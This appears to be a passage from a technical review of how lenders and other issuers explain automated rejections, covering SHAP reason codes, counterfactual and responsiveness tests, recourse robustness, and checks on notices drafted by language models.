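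The invented store could do this just by choosing the reference input. Suppose it doesn't want to admit that it judges apps by their publishers' other products. It could compare each app with others from similar publishers, which sounds fair. If the reference is an app with a privacy policy, no SMS request and the same kind of publisher, the rejected app gets +40 for the SMS request and 0 for everything else. The developer would learn only about the SMS request. If she removed it, her app would score 35 and the store would reject it again.

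Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. That seems right about the ranking, but it doesn't make every list defensible. No reference input can make the privacy policy count against this app, because the app has one and the formula only penalizes apps that don't, so a notice that gave it as a reason would be false. The issuer can still choose which true reasons to give, and that choice is harder for an applicant or a regulator to object to.

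The law could limit this freedom by specifying the reference and the method, but Regulation B does so only loosely. Bordt and colleagues conclude that denying the issuer any discretion would require forbidding black-box models and favoring interpretable ones.

### What an interpretable model settles

An additive model removes much of the ambiguity, because there are no joint points to divide and no order to average over. SHAP would give the same reasons as simple subtraction, which anyone could check, so it would be unnecessary. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, makes a similar point and warns that explainability is still far from solved even with a proof that SHAP works for these models.

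The lender still has to choose a reference, even with the scorecard, which is about as interpretable as a model can be. The reason ranked first was different when the reference was applicants who barely passed than when it was the average applicant.

Correlated features remain a problem too. Suppose two measures of overdue debt are nearly always equal. A model that gives one of them 30 points and the other none will make nearly identical predictions to a model that gives them 15 each, but the reasons will differ. Brunet and colleagues showed that, for a simple linear model, the range of weights that fit the data nearly equally well grows as two features become more correlated. Dropping one of the two measures or combining them before training mostly solves this, and the need to do so is easier to notice in a model that people can read.

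Zest AI, which sells complex credit models, objects that interpretable models are less accurate, so lenders who use them make more bad loans or turn away more people who would have repaid. It reports that switching to more accurate models has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without increasing risk. It also argues that even simple credit models use dozens of features, so lenders need computers to produce the reasons anyway.

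The company has an obvious interest in this argument, and the loss of accuracy varies. In the simulated credit card data of Nair and colleagues, a neural network constrained so that more overdue debt could never improve a score had an AUC of 0.797 on new cases, against 0.787 for an unconstrained network. The constrained network was not additive, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a fully interpretable model would lose, but it suggests that a lender should measure the loss on its own data before assuming there is one. If the loss is small, the simpler model seems clearly better for decisions that the lender must explain.

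### Checks an issuer can run

An issuer can find out how much its reasons depend on its choices by changing one at a time.

| Check | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | The same case and settings with new random samples | The number of samples, and how often the listed reasons change |
| Alternative references | All applicants, approved applicants and those who barely passed | The reference chosen and why, and any reason that appears with only one of them |
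| A second method | Another method that measures contributions, not slopes | Features that the methods rank differently or give opposite signs |
| A retrained model | At least five versions, trained on different random portions of the data | The version that made the decision, and any reasons that swap places |

If repeat runs give different reasons, the issuer can increase the number of samples. When the reasons differ because the references differ, the issuer needs to decide which comparison to make in the notice. Averaging the lists would only make that comparison less clear.

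Changing the seed may not be enough to show whether retrained models give different rankings. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produced identical rankings 50 times in a row when it used all the rows and features for every tree. When they trained it on different random 80% samples of the data, the rankings flipped again.

Caraker and colleagues also give a test for whether one feature reliably outranks another. Suppose that in five versions of a model, an applicant's payment record outweighs her income by 5, 8, −4, 6 and −1 points. The average gap is 2.8, and its standard error (the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of five) is about 2.3, so the ratio of the two is about 1.2. They treat a ranking as unreliable when this ratio is below 1.96, so the lender should not claim that her payment record mattered more. With only five models the test can miss real differences,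 so a lender might train more before concluding that the two features are tied. For model documentation, they suggest describing such features as interchangeable contributors and giving the estimated rate at which they swap ranks.

The issuer should choose its reference, method and number of samples before it sees the applications, and use the same choices for every applicant. A dated record of those choices would let a regulator check that the issuer did not pick the most convenient list of reasons for each applicant.

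## Testing whether changing the listed features would reverse the decision

Even if a list of reasons describes an applicant's score correctly and stays the same each time the lender recomputes it, changing the listed features may not get her accepted. The lender can check this by changing those features and running the model again. When researchers did this with a set of home equity loan applications, more than three-quarters of the lists computed with SHAP contained no feature that would have reversed the decision if changed on its own.

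### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

An attribution explains a score, but the applicant wants to change a decision, and the decision also depends on the threshold. Fernández-Loría and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that reads three yes-or-no features. Suppose that each feature is a problem with an application, that the applicant has all three, and that the lender rejects anyone who scores 1 or more:

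score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The applicant scores 22. Her Shapley values, measured against someone with no problems, are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃, so a list of reasons would begin with A₃. Yet if she solved that problem, her score would fall to 2 and the lender would still reject her. A₃ never affects anyone's decision, because it adds points only for people who also have A₁ or A₂, and either of those is already enough for a rejection.

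If we attribute the decision instead of the score, counting a rejection as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the Shapley values of A₁, A₂ and A₃ become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This correctly gives A₃ no weight, but the applicant can't tell from these values that she must solve both of the other problems. The values would be the same if the lender used the rule score = A₁A₂ with the same threshold, and under that rule solving either problem would be enough.

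Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a rule in which a feature has an importance of zero for a particular application, even though removing it would reverse the decision. Adding the feature pushes towards rejection or away from it, depending on which features were added before it, and these effects average out to zero.

The problem also arises with real data. The researchers simulated a lender using records of 71,938 loans from Lending Club, and had it deny anyone whose estimated probability of default was above 23%. For one denied applicant, they treated the loan amount and her income as the only features that could change. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either one to the average would have got her approved. They then made the lender stricter by lowering the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now needed both changes, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

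### What counts as a counterfactual explanation

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features where changing all of them to chosen values changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. The second condition keeps unnecessary features out of the set. Under the first rule above, the applicant has one counterfactual explanation, {A₁, A₂}. Under the second rule, she has two, {A₁} and {A₂}.

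The second condition protects applicants from advice that includes unnecessary changes. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine companies selling advertising space next to their explanations. A rejected job applicant who learns that she needed to know Python might see an advertisement for a programming course. An employer paid for such advertisements would have a reason to list unnecessary features that advertisers would pay for, producing what the researchers call a "spam explanation". Anyone with access to the model could detect these features by leaving out one at a time and checking whether changing the rest still reverses the decision.

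Fernández-Loría and colleagues find these sets with a search that begins with the single change that lowers the score most. If the decision stays the same, the program adds further changes until it flips, then removes any unnecessary ones. The program can also divide each fall in the score by the cost of the change, so that it tries lower-cost changes first. Giving a feature an infinite cost excludes it, which prevents advice such as telling a heart patient that he would be at lower risk if he were not male.

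One decision can have many counterfactual explanations. In the Lending Club simulation, two denied applicants had the same features at the top of their SHAP lists, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15. The only one they shared was that the loan was too large. The first applicant could also have qualified with a higher income combined with, for example, a longer credit history, while for the second a higher income alone would have been enough.

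These results depend on the values the researchers substituted, much as attributions depend on the reference input. The first applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than expected when compared with similar applicants whom the system approved. The explanation then no longer included the loan amount, only her income, which was $32,568 lower than expected. A substituted value may also differ from the applicant's own by more than approval requires. If an average income would lead to approval, a somewhat lower one might too.

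### The rejected app under three thresholds

The rejected app in the invented store has attributions of 35 points for the SMS request and 30 for the publisher's other apps. The store rejects any app that scores 30 or more. Dropping only the SMS request would leave the app's score at 35, and clearing only the publisher flag would leave it at 40, so the store would still reject it in either case. Making both changes would lower the score to 10 and reverse the decision. The app therefore has one counterfactual explanation, which contains both features.

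The attributions would be the same if the store used another threshold, but the advice would not:

| Store rejects apps at | After dropping SMS (35) | After clearing the publisher flag (40) | Changes needed | Score attributions (SMS, publisher) | Decision attributions (SMS, publisher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | Rejected | Rejected | Both | 35, 30 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 38 or more | Accepted | Rejected | Drop SMS | 35, 30 | 1, 0 |
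| 45 or more | Accepted | Accepted | Either one | 35, 30 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Attributing the decision to features singles out the middle case, but it gives the same result whether a developer must make both changes or can make either one.

Now suppose the developer can't change her publisher's record, perhaps because the store counts apps she has already withdrawn. Nothing she can do will bring the score below 35, so the app has a fixed prediction, meaning a rejection that no feasible change by the applicant would reverse. SHAP would still put the SMS request at the top of her list, so she might remove a useful feature from her app and still be rejected.

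If the mix of submissions stayed the same and the publisher flag could not be cleared, 69.8% of rejected apps could be accepted after one change. Another 8.7% would need to both add a privacy policy and drop the SMS request. For the remaining 21.5%, no available change would reverse the rejection.

### Counting the changes that would work

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turned this kind of check into a number for each feature:

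responsiveness score = feasible changes to the feature that lead to acceptance ÷ all feasible changes to the feature

They illustrate the responsiveness score with a 24-year-old applicant who has three loans and no guarantor. She can reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model would approve her with two or none but not with one, so two of the three options lead to approval and the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would also lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. She can't change her age at will, so it scores 0. A feature is responsive if it scores above zero, which means that some change to that feature alone would reverse the decision.

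The calculation requires a description of what people can change. Some constraints apply to one feature, such as a level of education that can only rise. Others connect several features. For example, a person can't both own and rent the same home, and someone without a savings account can't have a savings balance. Changing one feature may also change another. If an applicant builds up five more years of credit history, she will also be five years older, which may affect the model's decision. The program applies these effects before running the model again.

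When the features take only a few values, the program can try every feasible change; otherwise it tries a random sample of them. Like LIME and Kernel SHAP, this method works for any type of model.

If every feature has a score of zero, either the applicant cannot change the prediction or they must change at least two features together. The lender has to test combinations of features to find out which.

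Fixed predictions can arise without anyone intending them. In another example from Cheon and colleagues, a model predicts repayment from whether a person is at least 60 and whether she has at least $60,000 in savings. Among younger people with such savings, 30 repaid and 10 did not. In each of the other three groups, most people did not repay. The most accurate model therefore approves only younger people with such savings, and it rejects older applicants however much they save.

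### The lending experiment

Cheon and colleagues then measured how often ordinary lists of reasons contain a responsive feature. They used three public datasets:

- HELOC has 5,842 applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a home, after the researchers removed incomplete records.
- The German credit data cover 1,000 applicants.
- Give Me Some Credit covers 120,268 borrowers and records whether they fell seriously behind on a debt within two years.

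The researchers converted most features into yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone earns at least $5,000 a month, so that they could check every feasible change. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For each person a model denied, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, in line with the CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help applicants.

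The table gives the results for logistic regression. All the percentages are shares of the people denied.

| | HELOC | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change would be enough | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Several changes needed together | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Fixed prediction | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP list has no responsive feature | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
| LIME list has no responsive feature | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |
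| SHAP list without unchangeable features has no responsive feature | 70.3% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| LIME list without unchangeable features has no responsive feature | 76.8% | 59.4% | 56.0% |

The 77.3% figure for HELOC combines two kinds of failure. For 59.0% of the people denied, no single change would have worked, so no method could have listed a responsive feature. SHAP could have listed at least one for each of the other 41.0%, and did so for about 55% of them. LIME did so for about 18%. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP listed at least one for about 73% of the people who had such a feature. On the German data, it listed none for anyone, although nearly three-quarters of the people denied could have been approved by changing one feature.

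The experiment also suggests that a lender's choice of model can matter more to some applicants than its choice of explanation. On HELOC, 22.2% of the people denied by the logistic regression had fixed predictions, compared with 31.3% for the random forest and 53.1% for XGBoost. The three models ranked new cases almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.785 and 0.790. A lender that looked only at accuracy could easily choose the model that leaves more than half of its rejected applicants with no way to qualify. On Give Me Some Credit, only 0.2% of the people denied by the random forest had fixed predictions, compared with 15.6% for the logistic regression.

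Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders list responsive features, those an applicant could change to gain approval, instead of the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. In one example, an XGBoost model denied a person, and SHAP listed her history of late payments, use of available credit, age and number of dependents. The researchers treat three of these as unchangeable, and no change to the fourth would have led to approval. The responsive features were her monthly income and whether she had multiple credit lines.

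The second list is more useful to someone planning a new application, but an American lender couldn't legally send it in place of the first if the late payments were a principal reason for the denial. Regulation B would also prevent the lender from following the researchers' suggestion to withhold explanations from people with fixed predictions. A lender could avoid the conflict by giving the principal reasons and then separately stating which changes, if any, would lead to approval.

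### Why removing unchangeable features helps so little

A simpler remedy is to compute the attributions as usual and then leave out features that people can't change, such as age. Cheon and colleagues also tested this, and on HELOC it reduced the share of SHAP lists with no responsive feature from 77.3% to 70.3%. Only 0.2% of the filtered lists consisted entirely of responsive features.

In the earlier scorecard, the rejected applicant has 70 points and needs 100. If the lender removes her payment record from the list because she can't undo past late payments, her time in the job and her recent credit applications remain. Staying in her job long enough to earn full points would bring her to 95, and making no more credit applications for a while would bring her to 75. She needs both changes to reach 100, but she can't learn that from the list.

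A filter removes features that people cannot change at all, but the applicant needs to know whether she can change a listed feature by enough to reverse the decision, given everything else in her application. Filtering makes a larger difference when many of the features are unchangeable. It had more effect on the German data, where the researchers treated only 9 of 36 features as changeable, than on HELOC, where they treated 31 of 43 as changeable. Even so, almost two-thirds of the filtered SHAP lists for German applicants had no responsive feature.

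### Changes in an unexpected direction or amount

Even a responsive feature can mislead someone who doesn't know which way to change it or by how much. Cheon and colleagues studied this with a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept features such as income as exact amounts. Their XGBoost model denied 23,459 people.

One rejected applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had reduced this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to anything in between, so going from 66% to 55% would have turned an approval into a rejection. Another applicant had a monthly income of $4,100, and the model would have approved him only if he earned at least $581 less. A notice that gave low income as the reason for his rejection would have encouraged him to earn more, which would not have changed the decision.

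The researchers counted how many lists contained a feature that met three conditions: changing it could reverse the decision, the reversal held for every value past some threshold, and the required change was in the direction most people would expect. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one such feature, and none consisted entirely of them.

Some of these oddities probably come from a poorly controlled model. Its AUC was 0.937 on the training data and 0.830 on new cases, which suggests that it had learned chance patterns in the training data as well as real ones. A lender could prevent both examples by requiring that a higher income or lower credit use never worsen a score. Cheon and colleagues point out that a lender can also keep the model as it is and tell applicants which values would lead to approval. That would be accurate, but the lender should fix the model if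 the explanation would mean advising a customer to earn less.

### Which changes are feasible

All of these figures depend on what the researchers assumed people could change. Cheon and colleagues say that they used only constraints nobody could dispute, so their scores are upper bounds. A real applicant may face obstacles they don't know about, such as caring for a relative, which would stop her from working more hours. On this reasoning, she certainly has no feasible change if the program finds none, but she may be unable to make a change that it does find. The researchers also assumed that the side effects of a change were certain and the same for everyone, and they acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify for an individual.

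Some of the constraints are easier to dispute than the researchers suggest. In the German data, they treat the size and length of the loan as unchangeable, although an applicant can often ask for a smaller or shorter one. In HELOC, they don't allow an external estimate of the applicant's risk to change, even if she pays off her debts. If these features were allowed to change, some of the fixed predictions might disappear, and some SHAP lists that failed the test might pass.

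Other assumptions are too generous. In the version with exact amounts, the program could choose any monthly income up to about $3 million, and it counted all feasible changes equally. Income could therefore get a high responsiveness score just because the model approves people with extremely high incomes. A lender would need to set a realistic limit, such as a 20% raise within a year, before telling an applicant that her income is worth trying to raise.

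*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) offers ways to examine such assumptions. If a lender's staff disagree about what applicants can change, the lender can run the test under each set of constraints and see whether the result differs. It can also relax one constraint at a time to find out which one prevents a person's approval. In the German case, this would show how many people could qualify by borrowing less.

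The method also allows for uncertain side effects and gives the number of samples the lender needs. If about 300 randomly chosen feasible changes all end in rejection, the lender can conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that fewer than 1% of feasible changes would reverse the decision. This does not prove that none would, which might matter a great deal to an applicant who could find one of the rare changes that work.

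### The effort that a change takes

A common objection to counterfactual advice is that the smallest change in the model's inputs may not be the easiest for the applicant to make. Getting a $5,000 raise may take years, while asking for a smaller loan requires only a new application form. Lenders mostly don't know how hard each change would be for an applicant.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, respond by putting a weight on the difficulty of changing each feature and searching for the combination with the lowest total effort:

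effort = √(w₁δ₁² + w₂δ₂² + …)

Here δ is the size of the change to a feature and w is its weight. The lender can set the weights from experience or data, or the applicant can supply her own. Unchangeable features get very large weights.

Suppose an applicant is 10 points short of approval. She can change two features, which add 3 and 4 points per unit and have equal weights in the effort formula. The plan with the least effort changes the first by 1.2 units and the second by 1.6, for a total effort of 2. Changing only the second would take 2.5 units. Because the formula squares each change, it favors several small changes over one large one. This may suit someone who can make modest progress on everything, but it produces longer lists of changes.

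Fang and colleagues also offer a version that counts only the changes the applicant makes herself. If a higher income automatically lowers her ratio of debt to income, this version does not count the lower ratio as an extra change. This partly addresses the objection that features affect one another, although the researchers had to estimate those effects from data.

They work through the case of a mortgage applicant with an income of $92,000, a credit score of 662 and a loan worth 90% of the property's value. Their program proposes five plans, each of which changes five features. All five require a second borrower on the loan, a higher credit score, a slightly smaller loan, a lower debt ratio and more income. Two of them show how much depends on the weights:

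| | Plan 2 | Plan 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | +14.44 | +6.42 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.44 points | −3.11 points |
| Loan balance | −$1,920 | −$850 |
| Borrowers | +1 | +1 |
| Income | +$6,980 | +$99,320 |
| Calculated effort | 0.1587 | 0.1602 |

The formula rates the two plans as taking almost the same effort, but one requires a raise of less than 8% and the other requires the applicant to more than double her income. Few people would agree that these are about equally hard, so the weight on income seems far too low. The method usefully exposes the lender's assumptions about effort, but those assumptions can still be wrong.

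Lenders can also compare groups by the effort needed to reverse a rejection. In data on 9,195 mortgages, the women whom the researchers' model rejected were further from approval on average than the men it rejected, even when it approved both groups at nearly equal rates. Penalising this gap during training cut it by more than half with little loss of accuracy. These rejections were hypothetical, however, because everyone in the data had received a mortgage.

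### Changes that satisfy the model alone

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would change the system's decision, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues warn that it need not reveal anything about causes outside the system. For example, the person who could have qualified by opening more credit lines would not become any more reliable by opening them. The model may have learned that people with several credit lines tend to repay, perhaps because lenders have already judged them reliable.

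*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating the model as fixed, even though people who follow the advice may make it less accurate. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If thousands of applicants opened credit lines to qualify, the number of credit lines would no longer predict repayment as well.

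The proposed remedy is to consider how a change affects the real outcome as well as the prediction. A lender could then recommend paying off debt, which should make repayment easier, ahead of a change that improves only the prediction. Such advice is harder to produce because the lender must know what causes people to repay. It may also take the applicant more effort to follow, and if she cares only about getting this loan, she may prefer the easier change.

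An app store has another reason for caution, because spammers are among the people who most want to know how to pass its checks. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues describe the same concern with bot accounts on social networks, which may escape detection by posting more often or having fewer followers. Their test can measure how easily someone could game a model this way. For the invented store, telling a developer to remove an SMS request is fairly safe, because an app without SMS access can't misuse text messages. Telling her to spread her apps across several publisher accounts would also remove a flag, but it would help a spammer just as much.

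### Models that change before the applicant returns

Even good advice on how to reverse a rejection can become outdated when the lender retrains its model, as can the list of reasons for the rejection. When applicants compete for a limited number of places, the advice can become outdated even if the model stays the same. An employer who interviews the 20 best applicants can't promise that one more internship will be enough, since other applicants may improve too.

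Researchers have mostly responded by making the advice more cautious. Robust recourse looks for the closest set of changes that would satisfy, say, 95% of the models the lender might use next. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, show that as lenders demand more certainty, the advice becomes harder to carry out and less varied, and increasingly pushes everyone toward resembling the typical approved applicant. The safest targets lie where the data contain many successful applicants and few unsuccessful ones. The majority group tends to be well represented there, so people from smaller groups often have to change more.

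Ganesh and colleagues argue that the applicant shouldn't carry this whole burden, because the lender chooses the new model. When several models are equally accurate, the lender can pick one that keeps its earlier advice valid. Suppose a piece of advice would remain valid under 70% of the suitable new models. If the lender picks one at random, the advice fails 30% of the time. If it draws three at random and uses any that keeps the advice valid, the advice fails only when all three would invalidate it, which happens 2.7% of the time. The benefit will be smaller with thousands of applicants, because a model that keeps one person's advice valid may invalidate another's.

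The researchers tested the idea on 39 datasets by splitting each into an earlier and a later population. They trained a model on the earlier population, gave advice to the people it rejected, and then built a set of similarly accurate models from the later one. They also proved that selecting among such models lets lenders give less demanding advice without making it less reliable. Their experiments assume that people follow the advice exactly and that the population doesn't shift between the two periods, so the results may be weaker for a lender whose customers change a lot.

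Applicants' responses to the advice can also change the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a stricter requirement: if following the advice would have led the old model to accept an applicant, the updated model must accept them too, even after retraining on data from people who followed the advice. Advice to open more credit lines could easily fail this test, because a model retrained on data from people who opened them only to qualify may stop counting them in an applicant's favor.

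Fang and colleagues more modestly advise lenders to present their plans as illustrations, not promises of approval. That is honest, but the applicant still bears the risk of following a plan and being rejected anyway. A lender that gives an exact target could instead promise to judge her by the old model if she meets the target within a set period, such as six months. The lender would then sometimes approve people whom its new model would reject. If it finds that too risky, it should at least tell her how soon the target might change.

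## Writing the notice, by template or by language model

An issuer that knows its reasons for a rejection, and which changes would reverse it, still has to explain them in the notice. Much of this information can get lost because a typical reason code is only a few words long. A language model can write a fuller explanation, but it may get the facts wrong or give a true reason that leads the applicant to a second rejection.

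### What a short phrase leaves out

The invented store knows that the rejected app's request for SMS access raised its score, with an attribution of 35 points, and that a second feature contributed another 30. If the store sends only the reason code "App permissions", the developer learns none of this, not even which permission counted.

The store could restore the missing information one piece at a time:

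1. "App permissions."
2. "Version 2.4 of your app requests access to text messages." This adds the recorded value. If she had already removed the request in version 2.5, she would see that the store had scored an old file.
3. "The request raised your app's risk score." This adds the direction. Most developers would guess it here, but they could not guess it from a phrase such as "account age".
4. "Your app scored 75, and we reject apps that score 30 or more. Without the request, it would have scored 35." This adds the amount.
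5. "We would still reject it at 35, because your publisher account has many apps with few downloads." This adds the other reason.

The fourth version leaves out the attribution. If the store wrote that the SMS request accounts for 35 of the 75 points, the developer would expect a score of 40 after removing it. She would actually get 35, because removing the request also removes all 10 of the extra points that the two features produce together. Attributions are useful for choosing which reasons to list, but the number in the notice should come from running the model again.

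The fifth version prevents a more serious misunderstanding. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of features can mean either that the decision depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. The SMS request is enough to get the app rejected, since an app with that flag alone scores 40. But the rejection doesn't depend on it, because the store would reject the app without it too. A developer who reads "text message access" as the reason for her rejection will probably assume that the store would accept the app without it.

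### Letting a language model write the letter

An issuer can turn attributions into a letter by giving a language model the applicant's data, the features with the largest attributions and instructions on what to cover. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* used this kind of process to produce its loan letter about the 48-month repayment period. Unlike a reason code, the letter gives the applicant's recorded value, the average among approved applicants and a note that her credit history helped her. The average of 18 months is not a target, because she might qualify at 36 months or fail to qualify even at 18.

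The researchers had five language models explain adverse decisions from four datasets on credit, employment and education. Certain feature values sometimes led the models to make plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups, so those groups received less accurate explanations. When the prompt also disclosed a trait such as sex or age, the models explained less to some disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively. Withholding the trait mostly solved that problem, and using a more accurate language model removed the differences in accuracy, but neither was enough alone.

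Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe one failure in detail. Their credit model gave a 94% probability of default to an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor. The researchers gave phi-2, a small language model from 2023, the four largest factors and whether each raised or lowered the estimated risk. Its explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and venture plans, all of which had lowered it, and left out the size of the loan. The text was still fluent enough to get past a casual reviewer. This is a single case with a weak model, so it is little evidence of how often such errors happen today.

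Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks. Every feature in the text must be one that the issuer supplied, its direction must match the attribution, and the text must mention the most important feature. If a text fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, instead have the language model correct its draft. Their system extracts the rank, direction and value of each feature from the draft, compares them with the SHAP results and returns any errors to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90% after three rounds.

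Upstart describes a more cautious approach, in which a language model drafts one message for each group of features and a person edits it before the company uses it. A lender that works this way checks a few dozen messages instead of a new letter for every applicant.

A notice can pass all of these checks and still omit something important. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a past default had almost no attribution of its own, because the lender's internal loan grade already partly reflected it. A notice that gave the grade as the reason would describe the model accurately, but the borrower wouldn't learn that an old default had lowered the grade. The checks also can't show whether applicants who acted on the notice would be accepted.

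### When each of several reasons is enough

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V studies explanations that are true but don't help the person who acts on them. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission under the federal rules.

The language model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation. It did not mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the housing agency will reject it again because of the home.

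Arunkumar V proposes a criterion called recourse validity. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while all other facts stay the same. The applicant's request must also stay the same, because telling a student to apply for a different kind of aid doesn't help her get the aid she wanted.

We can use the criterion to work out when a true reason will fail. A reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial, whatever the other facts are. The family's denial has two reasons, {assets over the limit} and {owns a suitable home}. If only the assets change, the second reason still guarantees a denial.

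In general, an explanation meets the criterion only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. Changing the cited facts can't remove a reason that contains none of them, so the applicant would still be rejected. If the explanation cites one from every reason, the uncited facts don't contain a complete reason, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval. An explanation that gives one reason therefore works only if that reason shares a changeable fact with every other reason.

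Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs to see how often this happens. Four control access to computer systems. Two of these use the policy language Cedar, one for shared documents and one for a code-hosting site. The other two use Gatekeeper, which checks requests to run software on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. The remaining three sets of rules set eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid.

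In six of the seven systems, for at least 95% of the denials with several reasons, no single reason was enough. The exception was the code-hosting site, where the reasons share a fact about the user's role. These percentages count all possible combinations of facts, so they don't show how many real applicants have several reasons against them.

### How 20 language models explained the denials

Arunkumar V drew 60 denials from each system, 420 in total, half with several reasons and half with one. Twenty language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts. The standard prompt gave the model the rules, the request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the denial.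 In a sample of 200 explanations, the program's result was the same 95% of the time when a person listed the facts instead.

Checking whether an explanation was correct reliably identified helpful explanations only when a denial had one reason. For these denials, when the small models gave a true reason, their explanations usually met the criterion, and a correctness check separated helpful explanations from unhelpful ones with an AUC of 0.93. For denials with several reasons, the AUC across all 20 models was 0.49, no better than guessing. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for such a denial, 37% cited nothing that could have reversed it.

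Three language models asked to rate the explanations for correctness also barely distinguished the useful ones, giving 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. When the question was whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. An issuer would therefore need to test a judge against known answers before relying on it.

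Stronger models did much better. On the denials with several reasons, the small open models met the criterion in 23% to 70% of cases and the five frontier models in 92% to 99%. Turning on extended reasoning raised four open models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But every group did worse as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with extended reasoning | Frontier models |
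|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The simplest improvement was to ask the model to name every rule that caused the denial. This helped all 14 open models that had been below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations became longer, and in most of the small models a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant to the denial. Asking what the person would need to change made almost no difference in the three small models that Arunkumar V tested. Giving those models a computed list of all the reasons worked best, and they then met the criterion in 95% of cases on average.

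Even these figures make the explanations look better than they are, because an explanation meets the criterion if any change to the cited facts would work, including one it never suggests. Arunkumar V therefore also tested the exact changes the explanations proposed. When 13 models addressed the person directly, between 37% and 95% of their explanations met the criterion, but the advice worked as written in only 8% to 56%. An applicant who followed the advice could therefore change the right fact to the wrong value.

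### From exact rules to learned scores

These decisions all follow exact written rules, which a language model can read and a program can check in every possible case. A credit model that learned its weights from data has no such rules. When Gemma-4-31B had to explain the rule-based denials without seeing the rules, its success rate fell from 97% to 58%. A language model that sees only an applicant's data and a few attributions faces a similar problem, so the issuer has to supply the results of its own tests.

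The percentages don't carry over either, because a rejection by a learned score often results from several features together. The applicant in the earlier scorecard example has 70 points and needs 100. Two pairs of facts each guarantee her rejection: her payment record with her time in the job, and her payment record with her recent applications. Both pairs include the payment record, so a notice that gave either pair in full would meet the criterion.

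However, she can't undo her late payments, so she must improve both of the other features. A notice that named only one would be as inadequate for her as the explanation was for the family.

The criterion and the argument behind it therefore apply to any system that accepts or rejects, including one with a learned score. The invented store behaves like a set of exact rules at its threshold of 30, since any one flag is enough for a rejection. The lending experiment by Cheon and colleagues showed that how often the problem occurs depends on the model and on what people can change.

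### What readers assume about advice

An applicant may read more into a notice than is true, even when it cites every relevant fact and proposes a change that works. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank tells her that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

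Her plan rests on assumptions that may not hold for a complicated model. She assumes that exceeding the target can't hurt, so $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. She also assumes that the advice will still apply after other changes, such as getting older and earning more. She may tell a friend in a similar position to do the same, assuming that similar people need similar changes. The bank's explanation could be a correct counterfactual for her exact figures even if all of these assumptions are false.

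An Explanation Card adds the conditions under which its advice holds. The researchers' example, based on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and deposit at least 100 marks. It warns that the advice holds only "as long as you do not open a checking account". Housing and other loans make no difference to the advice, but a change of job might. The card also describes which similar applicants would receive the same advice. The warning is valuable because few people would guess that opening a checking account could hurt their application. It might also lead the bank to question its model.

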